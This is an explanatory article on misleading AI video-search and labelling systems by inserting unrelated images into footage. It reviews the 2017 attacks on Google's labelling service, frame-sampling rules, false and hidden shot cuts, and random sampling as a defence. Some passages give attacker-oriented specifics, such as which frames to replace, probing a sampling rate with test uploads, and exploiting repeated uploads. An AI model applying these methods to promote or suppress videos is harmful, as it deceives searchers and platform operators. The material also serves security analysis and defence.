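# Misleading AI video search by inserting unrelated images into footage

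## How does an AI system search video?

An image insertion attack places unrelated pictures among a video's frames, so that a search system describes or ranks the video by those pictures. A frame is one still image of a video. At 25 frames per second, each frame is on screen for 40 milliseconds, so a viewer may mistake an inserted one for a flicker. The attack matters wherever people find videos by what the images show rather than by the title, such as on video platforms, in broadcast archives and in moderators' tools for looking through footage. Researchers have studied it since 2017. It works because most of these search systems process only a small sample of the frames and condense it into a few labels or a list of numbers, which is all that later searches use.

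### From upload to result list

A 60-second video of someone cooking an omelette, recorded at 25 frames per second, has 1,500 frames. After the upload, software decodes the compressed file to rebuild the complete images. Running a large neural network on all 1,500 would take a lot of computation and add little information, since neighbouring frames are nearly alike. So the next step is frame sampling, which selects the few frames that the model will process.

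*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole sequence for a small open model from Google. The system typically starts by taking one frame per second, which leaves 60 of the 1,500 frames. It then reduces these to at most 32, sometimes by picking evenly spaced frames and sometimes by keeping the first 32. Either way, 1,468 frames, about 98 per cent of the video, never reach the model. When the system keeps the first 32, the record contains nothing from roughly the last 28 seconds of cooking.

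Next, a vision encoder divides each chosen frame into small square patches and turns them into at most 140 vectors (tokens), so 32 frames yield up to 4,480 tokens. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, processes these together, so the output for each frame depends partly on the other frames. Pooling then combines the sampled frames into one representation of the video, in this case by taking a plain average of the outputs. After a final rescaling, the result is the omelette video's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Models compute embeddings for texts, images and videos so that items with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together.

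The system stores that vector in an index next to the video's identifier. At four bytes per number, the vector takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit into about 3 gigabytes. Real collections can run to billions of entries, which is why Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, trained Alibaba's models to produce vectors that still work after an operator shortens them or stores them at lower precision. The system indexes a video before anyone types a query, so an inserted picture's effect on the vector remains for every later search until the operator indexes the video again.

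Now a user types "cooking an omelette". The same model turns these words into another vector of 768 numbers, and the search software looks for the stored vectors that lie nearest. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding q and the video's embedding v:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a query at (1, 0) would score 0.8 against a video at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a video at (0.6, 0.8), so the first video would rank higher. The software sorts the videos by this score to produce the result list. In a large collection, it uses an approximate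 search to find the nearest vectors without comparing the query with all of them.

Some systems add a second stage. In one test by Li and colleagues, an embedding model fetched the 100 best candidates, and a slower model, the reranker, then processed the query together with each candidate and estimated the probability that the candidate met the request. On video retrieval, the smaller reranker did not improve on the embedding search alone (53.2 points against 53.6), while the larger one scored 61.0. A reranker could catch a video that reached the list because of an inserted image, but it also works from sampled frames, and an image that entered the first sample may well enter the second.

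### Labels and embeddings

The pipeline above searches by embeddings, but an older design, still in use, searches over labels. A classifier with a fixed vocabulary estimates how probable each label is for each sampled frame or stretch of video, and the system keeps labels, such as "food", "kitchen" and "frying pan", whose probability is above some threshold. The index lists videos under each label, like the index of a book, so an operator can read it and see why a video came up. However, a query outside the vocabulary finds nothing unless another component translates it, and a set of labels cannot express who does what to whom. An inserted picture of a sports car may add "car" to the omelette video's labels or, where only the few most probable labels are kept, displace a correct one. The first insertion experiments attacked a system that assigned labels.

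Embedding search removed the fixed vocabulary. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made it common. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them on pairs of pictures and captions from the web, raising the cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowering it for the captions of other pictures. As a result, text and images share one vector space, and any phrase can serve as a query.

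CLIP handles single images. *CLIP4Clip* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2021) extended it to video by taking one frame per second, encoding each frame separately and averaging the results into one vector, which was compared with the caption's vector by cosine similarity. On MSR-VTT, a standard set of 10,000 short videos with captions, this method ranked the right video first for 42.1 per cent of queries, compared with 22.0 per cent for an earlier system, ClipBERT. A more elaborate variant, which used a further transformer to compare caption and frames jointly, reached only 37.8 per cent. Luo and colleagues concluded that averaging works better when training data are scarce and that larger datasets favour a component that learns the order of frames. Averaging ignores that order and gives every sampled frame the same weight, even if the frame is an unrelated inserted image.

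By late 2025 the field had largely moved on to multimodal large language models, which accept images and video as well as text. In *Towards Universal Video Retrieval*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 14 existing models with two of their own on 16 datasets, giving each model eight evenly spaced frames per video and no sound, speech or metadata. Their larger model averaged 0.573, compared with 0.390 for CLIP4Clip. But on MSR-VTT, InternVideo2-6B, a model from the CLIP family, still beat theirs by 0.485 to 0.464, though it may have had related material in its training data. CLIP4Clip also outscored all the newer models when the query was an image or a clip.

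The leading models of 2026 follow the same recipe with larger networks and more training data. In January, Li and colleagues reported the top score, 77.8, on MMEB-V2, a benchmark of 78 tasks over images, videos and scanned documents. By late August, *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) had passed it with 80.6. The more recent *OmniEVIE* (2026) scores 77.96 on MMEB-V2 but leads on a successor benchmark with more text tasks, whose official setting allows eight frames per video. The Google models average all their outputs, as Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) explain for the larger of them in *Gemini Embedding 2*. The Alibaba and Tencent models instead use the output at one marker placed after the video, which can draw on everything before it. Both methods represent the sampled frames with a single vector.

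Tencent uses the model of Zhou and colleagues for search and recommendation on WeChat, including its video service, Channels. Such models make mistakes even without an attacker. The best model of Li and colleagues scored 58.7 out of 100 on the five video-retrieval datasets in MMEB-V2, which measure how often the right item is ranked first. The Tencent model can embed a video together with a transcript of its speech, and most platforms also weigh titles, descriptions and viewing figures. A picture that changes the visual embedding therefore affects only part of such a ranking, and outsiders seldom know how large a part.

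### Videos, shots and keyframes

The omelette video can have more than one entry in the index. Suppose it consists of twelve shots, each an uninterrupted run of frames from one camera. Software finds the boundaries between shots by looking for abrupt changes between neighbouring frames. An operator can index the whole video as one vector, each shot as its own vector, or one representative frame per shot, called a keyframe. Indexing shorter units lets a user jump to the right moment but requires more entries.

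Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, used a keyframe index. Their collection of web videos came divided into about a million shots with one keyframe each, and they ranked these keyframes against 190 text queries with seven CLIP-type models. Operators often have to split long recordings anyway. When Google opened Gemini Embedding 2 to developers, Choi and Duerig (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, gave the limit for one video input as 120 seconds, so an hour of footage must be split into at least 30 pieces unless someone shortens it first.

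The effect of an inserted picture depends on whether the system indexes whole videos or keyframes. If it indexes whole videos and samples a picture of a sports car inserted into a cooking video, it combines that picture with 31 cooking frames into one vector. If it indexes keyframes, the picture has no effect unless the software picks it to represent the shot, in which case that entry contains no cooking.

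A search query can be text or a video. Text-to-video retrieval ranks the videos in a collection by how well they match a written query. In search by example, the user submits a video and the system looks for similar ones. One form of this is near-duplicate search, which looks for almost identical segments. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUVR* that neither kind of query is enough alone, because words describe visual detail poorly and an example video includes content the user doesn't care about. Their benchmark therefore pairs 1,050 example videos with written descriptions and searches about 53,000 videos from the Chinese platform Bilibili. An embedding index handles both kinds of query in nearly the same way, but a video query's vector comes from frames instead of words, so the query also goes through frame sampling and pooling.

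### What the attacker controls

The attacker can add, replace, repeat and position frames in the video she uploads, but she cannot change other people's queries, the index or the model. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval*, make the same assumption about open platforms such as YouTube, where anyone can search and upload but nobody can interfere with another user's query.

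An attacker may want to promote a video or suppress it. Promotion makes the video rank higher for a chosen query. For example, the attacker could insert pictures of a sports car into an omelette video so that it appears near the top of the results for "sports car". Suppression makes a video rank lower for a query that it matches. Someone who uploads a pirated football match might insert pictures of landscapes so that it ranks low in searches for "football match". Tian and colleagues expect promotion to be harder. A video can move away from a query in almost any direction, but promotion must bring it closer to the query than its rivals are. To promote a video for several queries at once, the attacker has to move it into the small region that is close to all of them.

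An attacker realistically has to target several queries, because she cannot know how people will phrase their search. Tran and Rossetto found that even adding a full stop to a query can change which keyframes rank first, and that synonyms and paraphrases change the top results far more. A video that ranks first for "sports car" may therefore rank lower for "fast red convertible".

In a white-box attack, an attacker knows all of the model's internals and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In a grey-box attack she knows some of the internals, and in a black-box attack she knows none of them, though she may still see what the system returns. Studies define these terms differently. Tian and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who has the text and video encoders but not the component that compares their outputs, and in their black-box tests she knows only the broad category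 of a video. Their method computes an adversarial perturbation, a small change to pixel values that alters a model's output. They target only queries related to the video, reasoning that a cooking video would stand out among sports results. Inserting an ordinary photograph of a car requires no knowledge of the model, and the attacker can target a query unrelated to the video.

### Measuring a result list

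The experiments repeatedly use two measures. Recall@K, or R@K, is the share of queries for which the wanted video is among the first K results. The median rank is the middle value when the ranks of the wanted videos are sorted, and lower is better. An invented collection of five videos, each the right answer to one query, illustrates both measures before and after the attacker inserts car pictures into the omelette video.

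| Query | Rank of the wanted video before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Sports car on a racetrack | 1 | 2 |
| Cooking an omelette | 1 | 1 |
| Harbour at dusk | 2 | 2 |
| Repairing a bicycle | 3 | 3 |
| Dog on a beach | 5 | 5 |

Before the attack, two of the five wanted videos rank first, so R@1 is 40 per cent. Four rank in the top three, so R@3 is 80 per cent, and the median rank is 2. The omelette video then takes first place for the racetrack query and pushes the real car video down to second. R@1 drops to 20 per cent, but R@3 and the median rank do not change. A successful promotion can therefore barely show up in the figures that researchers usually report for a search system, so a study of promotion has to include the rank of the attacker's own video under the query she chose. The standard figures reflect suppression better, because the video that falls is the wanted one. If the omelette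 video had dropped from first to fourth under its own query, R@1 and R@3 would both have fallen by 20 percentage points.

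## What happened when researchers inserted pictures into videos that Google's system labelled?

The first experiments on image insertion, in 2017, measured labels rather than search rankings. They tested the Cloud Video Intelligence API, a labelling service that Google had announced that March for developers to build into their own applications. The service took a video from Google's cloud storage and returned labels for the whole video, each with a confidence score. It also returned the points where the shot changed and labels for each shot. Google promoted the service as a way to search video archives like text documents, so its output could fill the kind of label index described above.

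In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (2017), Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran of the University of Washington tested the API on 24 March 2017 with only black-box access. They first ran three sample videos from Google's demonstration website unaltered, and the service returned sensible labels. For the video "Animals", these were "animal", "wildlife", "zoo", "terrestrial animal", "nature", "tourism" and "tourist destination".

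The researchers then chose a photograph of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop, inserted it into the video once every two seconds, and ran the altered copy through Google's system. At 25 frames per second, that is one frame in 50, or 1.2 seconds of a one-minute video. In all twelve combinations of video and picture, the system's most confident label described the inserted picture.

In April the team, now with Andrew Clark of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, ran the same twelve combinations with one picture inserted every second, an insertion rate of 4 per cent. *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The table gives the top label and its confidence at both rates.

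| Video and interval between pictures | Car | Building | Food plate | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 2 seconds | Audi 98% | Building 89% | Pasta 99% | Laptop 91% |
| Animals, 1 second | Audi 98% | Building 97% | Pasta 99% | Laptop 98% |
| GoogleFiber, 2 seconds | Audi 98% | Classical architecture 95% | Noodle 99% | Laptop 91% |
| GoogleFiber, 1 second | Audi 98% | Classical architecture 95% | Noodle 99% | Laptop 98% |
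| JaneGoodall, 2 seconds | Audi 98% | Classical architecture 95% | Pasta 99% | Laptop 91% |
| JaneGoodall, 1 second | Audi 98% | Classical architecture 95% | Pasta 99% | Laptop 98% |

The lower labels on each list also described the inserted picture. When a picture of a laptop appeared once every two seconds in "JaneGoodall", the service returned "laptop" (91 per cent), "personal computer" (83), "consumer electronics" (51), "computer monitor" (41) and "computer hardware" (41), and nothing from the film itself. If a search index were built from these labels, this one edit would make the film appear in searches for "laptop" and disappear from searches for any of its real subjects.

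### How the team found the sampled frames

In the first paper, Hosseini and colleagues wrote only that the pictures had to go "in appropriate places". Quartz's *Artificial intelligence used by Google to scan videos could easily be tricked* pointed out that the researchers had not worked out why the attack succeeded, a question the second study answered.

Hosseini and colleagues first submitted the same video several times. The labels, confidence scores and shot changes were identical each time, so the service was not choosing frames at random. They then made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same photograph of a building. The service returned ten labels, all about buildings. In one altered copy, they replaced the first frame of every second with a photograph of a car. The service returned no building labels for this copy, only fourteen car labels, from "Audi" and "vehicle" down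 to "bumper". In another copy, they put the car in the second frame of every second, and the service returned the ten building labels again.

The researchers then inserted the car picture at the third frame of each second, then the fourth, and so on to the last. None of these positions produced a car label. The video ran at 25 frames per second, and only one of the 25 positions determined the result. The first altered copy had 60 frames of the car and 1,440 of the building, and the software had evidently processed only the 60 car frames. The researchers found the same pattern in videos with other lengths, frame rates, qualities and compression formats.

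With the car in the second frame, the service returned the same ten building labels, but the last three were in reverse order. If the service lists labels from highest to lowest confidence, the car did have a slight effect. Compression may explain this, although that is a guess. A compressed file stores many frames as differences from their neighbours, so altering one frame can slightly change how the others look after decoding.

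The finding means that two videos with the same first frame in every second should get the same labels, even if all their other frames differ. An attacker could therefore insert frames from another video instead of a still photograph. If she replaced the first frame of each second in her omelette video with the matching frame from a film of a car race, the omelette video would get the labels of the race. She wouldn't need to change the soundtrack, because the team found that changing the audio didn't affect the output.

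Google now documents the sampling rate that the team had to infer. According to Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels*, the service labels individual frames "with one frame per second sampling". The page does not specify which frame the software takes from each second, and an attacker also needs to know that.

### Fainter pictures and noise

A full photograph of a car in a wildlife film is easy to find for anyone who steps through the frames. Hosseini and colleagues therefore tried weaker changes. Instead of replacing a frame, they blended it with the photograph, giving the original frame a weight of 75 per cent and the photograph 25 per cent:

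new frame = 0.75 × original frame + 0.25 × photograph

The blended frames look like the original scene with a faint image of a car over it, but the service still returned only labels for the car. This is harder to explain than the replacement result, because three quarters of the signal in every blended frame came from the real video. The classifier must have responded far more strongly to the car's outlines than their faintness would suggest.

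They also added impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen pixel values fully dark or fully bright. Noise in 5 per cent of the values, again only in the first frame of each second, was enough to make the service return entirely irrelevant labels. Because the service sampled frames, only one frame in 25 needed noise. An attacker can use this to suppress a video but hardly to promote one, because she cannot choose which wrong labels appear. The weakness probably lay in the image classifier and had little to do with video. UW ECE's *UW Security Researchers Show that Google's AI Tool for Image Analysis* (2017), a report from the researchers' department, describes how the same group had found that noise also defeated Google's tool for labelling single images.

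The team also tried a more sophisticated method, submitting videos made of adversarial examples, which are images with small computed changes that mislead a classifier. The service labelled these videos correctly. The team had expected difficulties because lossy compression tends to remove faint, fine-grained changes before the classifier receives the frame. A photograph of a car survives compression well, and an attacker can use it without knowing anything about the classifier, since any classifier that recognises cars will recognise it.

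### False cuts and hidden cuts

Inserting a picture of a car into each second of the building video also changed how the system divided the video into shots. It treated the original as one shot but split every altered copy into 60, one per second, regardless of where in each second the car appeared. The part of the software that detects cuts must therefore have compared frames throughout the video, including those that the labelling part ignored. All 60 shots got car labels when the car was in the first frame of each second, even though almost every frame showed the building. They got building labels when the car was in any other frame.

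To see how the service found cuts, Hosseini and colleagues built a simple detector of their own. It converts each frame to grey and counts how many pixels have each grey value, which gives a histogram. It then adds up the differences between the histograms of neighbouring frames:

v(t) = Σ |H(t, g) − H(t−1, g)|, summed over all grey values g

Here H(t, g) is the number of pixels in frame t with grey value g. The detector treats a peak in v above 30,000 as a cut and discards shots shorter than ten frames. A pixel that changes grey value adds 2 to the sum, so the threshold corresponds to 15,000 pixels. The team's frames were usually 300 by 500 pixels, which makes this a tenth of the picture. On the three sample videos, this detector found mostly the same cuts as Google's service.

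The researchers could now use their own detector to plan attacks, then test them on Google's. To hide a cut, they replaced the frames on either side of it with averages of their neighbours, and widened the average until v fell below the threshold. When they did this to every cut in three sample videos, Google's service reported each video as a single shot. Adding a false cut took a smaller change. In the one-minute building video, they raised every pixel value of one frame by 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the service reported a shot change there.

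These attacks matter for search when an operator indexes shots separately. Hiding the cuts in a twelve-shot video can merge twelve entries into one, so users may no longer be able to jump to a brief scene. The shot list can also expose the insertion attack, because an operator who checks it might notice that a wildlife film oddly has a cut every second.

### Why did the real frames leave no labels?

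When researchers inserted one picture every two seconds, the pictures made up only half of the sampled frames. A one-minute video would give the classifier 30 frames of the inserted car and 30 of animals, yet the service returned only car labels. Neither paper explains why.

The simplest ways of combining frame scores, averaging them or taking the highest, can't explain this result. Even if each car picture scored 100 per cent for "Audi", the 30 animal frames would score close to zero, so the average would be about 50 per cent, not the 98 per cent the service reported. Taking the highest score would explain the 98 per cent, but the animal labels should then have remained too.

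When Hosseini and colleagues inserted the picture less often than once every two seconds, some videos got labels for both the picture and the original content. When they replaced two randomly chosen frames in every second, to simulate a service that samples at random, no label for the picture appeared, and the output was mostly the same as for the original video. At 25 frames per second, two random replacements put the picture into about 8 per cent of the sampled frames, or roughly 5 out of 60. So the picture produced no labels when it made up only a few of the sampled frames, produced all of them when it made up half, and could produce some of them in between.

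One conjecture that fits this pattern is that the service averaged raw scores, or the features from which it computed them. Many classifiers first compute a raw score s for each label, which can be any positive or negative number, and convert it to a probability only at the end, with the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Averaging before that conversion could let a very clear image outweigh an equal number of less clear ones. In an invented example, the car picture has a raw score of 12 for "Audi" and −6 for "animal", while an ordinary animal frame has −4 for "Audi" and 2 for "animal". On its own, the animal frame would get "animal" with 88 per cent confidence. The averages over 60 sampled frames are as follows.

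| Car pictures among 60 sampled frames | Calculated "Audi" | Calculated "animal" | What the team observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 79% | No labels for the picture |
| 20 | 79% | 34% | Labels for both, in some videos |
| 30 | 98% | 12% | Only labels for the picture |

Whether a label at 34 per cent appears depends on the cut-off. The "JaneGoodall" list above included labels at 41 per cent, so the cut-off in 2017 was no higher than that. Today the default is 30 per cent for whole videos and shots, according to Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.videointelligence.v1*. In the same reference, the standard video labels are described as "topical", and more detailed "presence" labels are available with the newest model. A system that names a video's topics might well drop a subject that scores weakly, although a current manual doesn't show how the software worked in 2017.

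The results only partly fit this explanation. If the service averaged raw scores, confidence should rise when the share of pictures doubles from half to all of the sampled frames. Confidence in "Laptop" did rise, from 91 to 98 per cent, but "Audi" stayed at 98 and the food labels at 99. Perhaps those scores had already reached the top of the service's scale.

Another possible explanation is that the service used only the first sampled frame of each shot. Each inserted picture starts a new shot, so the service would have skipped the animal frames that followed. However, one picture every two seconds should then have changed most of the shot labels too, and Hosseini and colleagues considered shot labels harder to change and used one picture per second for them. The "Animals" video also has its own cuts, which would start shots without any car in them. A series of building-and-car videos with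 the car in 5, 10, 15 or more of the sampled frames would show how confidence depends on the car's share of the frames, but neither paper contains one.

### Reactions, and the service today

The University of Washington publicised the first study in a press release on 3 April 2017, *Google's AI tool for video searches can be easily deceived*, and UW ECE lists about thirty outlets that covered it. Google did not respond to Quartz's request for comment, or to Motherboard's in time for publication, and no later reply seems to be on record. Some of the coverage overstated the stakes. Quartz had to correct a claim that YouTube used the same algorithms, and Marketing Dive noted that no Google product was using the service at the time. The tests therefore did not show that anyone could mislead YouTube in this way.

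The evidence is also narrow in other ways. Both papers give detailed results for the same three sample videos and four photographs. The second paper reports that tests on several other videos all succeeded, but does not say how many there were. It confirms the first paper's results with a different insertion rate, but it comes from the same laboratory, so it is not an independent replication. Neither study tested search queries. A video labelled "Audi" becomes a candidate when a user searches for that word, but the tests do not show where it would rank.

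Google may also have changed the software since April 2017, so the results may not apply to the current version. As of April 2026, the newest entry in the release notes, Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API*, was from November 2021. Google will shut the service down on 14 September 2027 and recommends that customers move to its Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*. The 2017 tests cannot be repeated on the same service after that date.

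## When does an inserted picture reach the model?

An inserted picture can affect a label or an embedding only if the software samples it or a surrounding frame in which compression has left traces of it. In the 2017 tests, moving the car photograph by a single frame removed its labels, so labels can depend heavily on how the software chooses frames.

If the attacker replaces the first frame of every second of the 60-second omelette video with a picture of a car, she changes 60 of its 1,500 frames, or one in 25. The car is then on screen for a total of 2.4 seconds.

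### Fixed positions

All 60 of the software's samples show the car if it takes the first frame of every second, but none do if it takes the tenth. An attacker who doesn't know which frame the software takes can instead put a car in every 24th frame. The car then appears at each of the 25 positions within a second in turn, so two or three of the 60 samples, only about 4 per cent, will show it whichever position the software uses.

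Other systems take a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, however long the video is. With 32 frames, the spacing is 1.875 seconds in a one-minute video and 3.75 seconds in a two-minute one. An attacker who knows the positions can fill the whole sample by replacing only those 32 frames. They make up a smaller share of a longer video, 2.1 per cent at one minute and 1.1 per cent at two. But the positions are harder to predict, because trimming a few seconds moves nearly all of them. Programs also differ in whether they take the start or the middle of each interval.

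"Evenly spaced" can be ambiguous too. If the software picks 32 positions directly from the 1,500 frames, starting at the first and rounding down, only four of the samples fall on the first frame of a second and show the car. But if it extracts the first frame of every second and then thins those 60 frames to 32, every sample shows the car. Schechter Vera and colleagues describe a two-step process like this for EmbeddingGemma 2 but don't specify which frame it takes from each second.

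### Random sampling

Hosseini and colleagues proposed random sampling as a countermeasure. The software would process as many frames as before but choose them at random, so an attacker could no longer predict where to insert an image so that it would be processed. The sampling rule would also be much harder to work out, because the same video would give different outputs each time.

Their appendix gives the probability that a picture gets through. If the attacker replaces K of the r frames in a second, and the software samples L of those r frames without repeats, then:

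P(at least one picture) = 1 − ∏ (r − K − i + 1) / (r − i + 1), multiplied over i = 1 to L

The average number of sampled pictures is KL/r. With one replaced frame in 25 and one sample per second, each sample has a 1/25 chance of showing the car. The software misses the car for the whole minute only if all 60 samples miss it, each with a probability of 0.96, so the chance of sampling at least one car is 1 − 0.96^60, or about 91 per cent. The table compares this with other sampling schemes for the same altered video. The figures in the last three rows are calculated for independent draws, an approximation that makes almost no difference with 1,500 frames.

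| How the software samples | Frames sampled | Average number showing the car | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame of each second | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Tenth frame of each second | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| One random frame per second | 60 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 32 random frames | 32 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 12 random frames | 12 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 8 random frames | 8 | 0.3 | 28% |

Smaller samples miss the car more often, but a single frame of it makes up an eighth of a sample of eight, compared with a sixtieth of the largest sample. The car's average share is 4 per cent in all four random schemes, the same as the insertion rate. With 60 random frames, the chance that six or more show the car is only about 3 per cent, and the chance that half of them do is practically zero. Random sampling therefore limits the picture's share of the sampled frames but does not keep it out. To fill half of a random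 sample, the attacker would have to replace about half of the video, which any viewer would notice.

Random sampling works as a defence only if the software draws each position separately. If a programmer randomises only the starting frame and then takes every 25th frame, the inserted picture's average share is still 4 per cent, but it fills all 60 samples in an average of one upload out of 25 and none in the others. An attacker who uploads the video 17 times has an even chance that at least one copy is indexed entirely as a car.

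Repeated uploads also help the attacker when sampling is properly random, though much less. The system usually samples each upload once. If it takes 12 random frames, the car has a 39 per cent chance of being sampled from one copy, and a 91 per cent chance from at least one of five. But when a copy's sample includes the car, usually only one of the 12 frames shows it.

### The 2017 test of random sampling

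Hosseini and colleagues could not change how Google's service sampled videos, so they inserted the pictures at random times instead. They reasoned that sampling at regular intervals from a video with randomly placed pictures should produce the same mixture of frames as sampling at random from a video with regularly placed pictures. With two random replacements per second, the service returned mostly the original labels and no labels for the inserted picture.

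The inserted pictures almost certainly reached the classifier. In a one-minute video, the chance that none of the 60 samples showed the picture is under 1 per cent. The test therefore measured how the service treated a picture that made up about 8 per cent of its samples. The result supports the countermeasure for labels, at least at that share. The paper doesn't give the number of videos in this test or list the labels that changed, and the team left the exact effect of a small share to future work.

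The result does not apply directly to embedding search, because an average of frame embeddings has no cut-off below which a subject disappears. A separate calculation is needed to find how much one sampled picture can change a match.

The team also suggested random sampling for shot detection. The software would sample perhaps ten frames per second at random, compare each with the next sampled frame, and average the results of several runs. At 25 frames per second, each run would include a given inserted frame 40 per cent of the time, so a false cut would appear in only some runs. The method loses the exact moment of each cut and may miss very short shots. It also needs a higher threshold, since frames further apart differ more even within one shot. The team did not report testing this method.

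### One keyframe per shot

Choosing frames by shot may help the attacker, because an unrelated picture is itself an abrupt change. According to Microsoft's *Scene, shot, keyframe detection insight overview*, Azure AI Video Indexer selects keyframes this way, separating shots by abrupt or gradual changes in colour.

Suppose the attacker replaces a single frame in the middle of one of the omelette video's twelve shots with a picture of a car. A shot detector with no minimum shot length finds a cut before the car and another after it, so it splits that shot into three. If the index stores one keyframe per shot, it now has 14 entries for the video instead of 12, and one of them shows only the car. The picture is on screen for 40 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the running time. The attacker doesn't need to know which frames the system samples, and choosing the most representative frame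 of each shot doesn't help, because the car's shot has only one frame.

This is an inference from how detectors work, since the 2017 studies did not test a keyframe index. In the first study, Hosseini and colleagues found that inserting one picture every two seconds completely altered the pattern of shot changes that Google's service reported. But the service seems to have joined each picture to the frames beside it. If it had treated each picture and each stretch of building frames as separate shots, it would have reported about 120 shots in the building video, not 60.

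A minimum shot length prevents one-frame shots. One open-source tool discards segments shorter than two seconds because, according to its guide *scene detection*, they are usually flash frames or detection errors. Discarding a short segment removes the inserted picture from the index, but if the software merges the segment into a neighbouring one instead, it may still sample the picture.

False cuts could even help the attacker get inserted pictures sampled. Suppose a system makes segments at least four seconds long, starts a new one at each abrupt change and always samples the first frame. A picture of a car inserted every four seconds would then be the first frame of all 15 segments in a one-minute video. The attacker would have replaced 15 frames, or 1 per cent of the video, without knowing any sampling schedule. A system that samples the middle frame of each segment would miss all 15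 pictures.

### What current products document

Developers can build video search with an embedding model rented from a cloud provider, and some providers publish their rules for sampling frames. The rule for a single model can depend on which service the developer uses. Google Cloud's *Get multimodal embeddings* lists an adjustable default of one frame per second for Gemini Embedding 2, while Google's *Embeddings*, the guide for the separate Gemini API, lists a limit of 32 frames per video for the same model. A one-minute video therefore yields 60 frames by default on Google Cloud and 32 on the Gemini API.

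Amazon's cloud business, AWS, documents how its embedding services split a video into parts but not how many frames they take from each part. This is true for Amazon's own Nova model (*Complete embeddings request and response schema*) and for a model from the start-up TwelveLabs (*TwelveLabs Marengo Embed 2.7*).

| Embedding service | Documented rule | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
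| Gemini Embedding 2 on Google Cloud | 1 frame per second, at most 120 frames | Frame rate, start and end |
| Gemini Embedding 2 through the Gemini API | 1 frame per second up to 32 seconds, then 32 evenly spaced frames | No sampling setting listed |
| Google's older multimodalembedding@001 | One embedding per 16 seconds, no frame rate given | Interval, from 4 seconds |
| Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings | One embedding per 5 seconds, no frame rate given | Segment length, 1 to 30 seconds |
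| TwelveLabs Marengo 2.7 on AWS | One segment per detected shot, at least 4 seconds long, no frame rate given | Minimum length, or fixed segments instead |

Of these, only the Gemini API has a sampling rule that is both public and apparently fixed. The rate for the labelling service from the 2017 tests is also public. Google Cloud publishes a rate for Gemini Embedding 2, but an outsider cannot tell whether a particular operator has kept it. Neither of Google's pages on the model specifies which frame the software takes from each second or interval.

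Length limits also affect whether a picture reaches the model. The older Google model covers only the first two minutes by default, so a picture after that has no effect unless the developer requests further segments. Gemini Embedding 2 accepts up to 8,192 tokens per request, and Google Cloud calculates that a video with its soundtrack reaches this limit after about 81 seconds. The service drops the excess without a warning. An attacker might therefore put her pictures near the beginning, where the model is most likely to process them.

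By default, TwelveLabs' platform produces an embedding for each segment and another for the whole file, according to the company's *Video embeddings*, so a sampled picture could affect both embeddings. Segments can follow scene changes, with a default minimum of two seconds, or have a fixed length. The specifications in TwelveLabs' *Marengo 3.0* cover file sizes, durations and the smallest objects that the model detects, but not a frame rate. The company has since released version 3.5. With some managed services, the customer has no part in the process. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Video and image search in Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Base using Marengo 3.0* (2026) shows a developer uploading a ten-minute clip of a World Cup final without any preparation, because the AWS service segments the video and samples the frames itself.

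AWS discloses more about Nova 2 Lite, which answers questions about videos but does not produce search embeddings. AWS says the model takes one frame per second from videos of up to 16 minutes and 960 frames from anything longer. AWS's *prompting video understanding* explains that the low rate in the Nova models is a compromise between detail and cost, and fast sports footage may suffer from it. In a two-hour film, the sampled frames are 7.5 seconds apart. An attacker who knew which frames would be sampled could replace them all by changing about 0.5 per cent of the film.

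Anyone with an account can work out an undocumented sampling rate by submitting test videos and seeing which replaced frames change the embedding, much as the 2017 team did with labels. Testing half of the remaining positions at a time, five videos are enough to find one position out of 25. This works for the service's standard settings, but it doesn't reveal what a particular video platform does with an upload before it calls the service.

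### Re-encoding and frame-rate conversion

Video platforms commonly convert uploads to their own formats, and an inserted frame has to survive this conversion if the software samples the converted copy. Hosseini and colleagues bypassed this step in their 2017 tests by putting the altered videos directly into Google's cloud storage. There seems to be no published measurement of how a large platform's conversion affects a single inserted frame, so the analysis below relies on how compression works and on arithmetic.

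Re-encoding at the same frame rate normally keeps every frame but loses some detail. When a picture of a car interrupts a cooking scene, almost the whole image changes, so the encoder must either use a lot of data for that frame or store it coarsely. A coarsely stored car is probably still recognisable, since Google's classifier recognised even a faint one blended into another scene. If an attacker adds noise to every frame, the encoder has to lower the quality of the whole video to keep the file small, but noise in one frame per second adds little data.

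A change of frame rate can remove the picture. When a converter reduces 50 frames per second to 25 by dropping every other frame, a picture at a random position has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Converting from 30 to 25 drops one frame in six, so the chance is 83 per cent. Converting from 25 to 30 adds frames, usually by repeating some, so no picture disappears and about one in five appears in two frames. A picture at the exact start of a second tends to survive more often than one at a random position, because at any whole-number rate the original and the converted video both have a frame at that moment.

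Some converters blend neighbouring frames instead of dropping them. If a converter averages each pair of frames to reduce 50 frames per second to 25, the car remains in one frame at 50 per cent weight. That is twice the weight that was enough to change all of Google's labels in 2017, although other models may respond differently.

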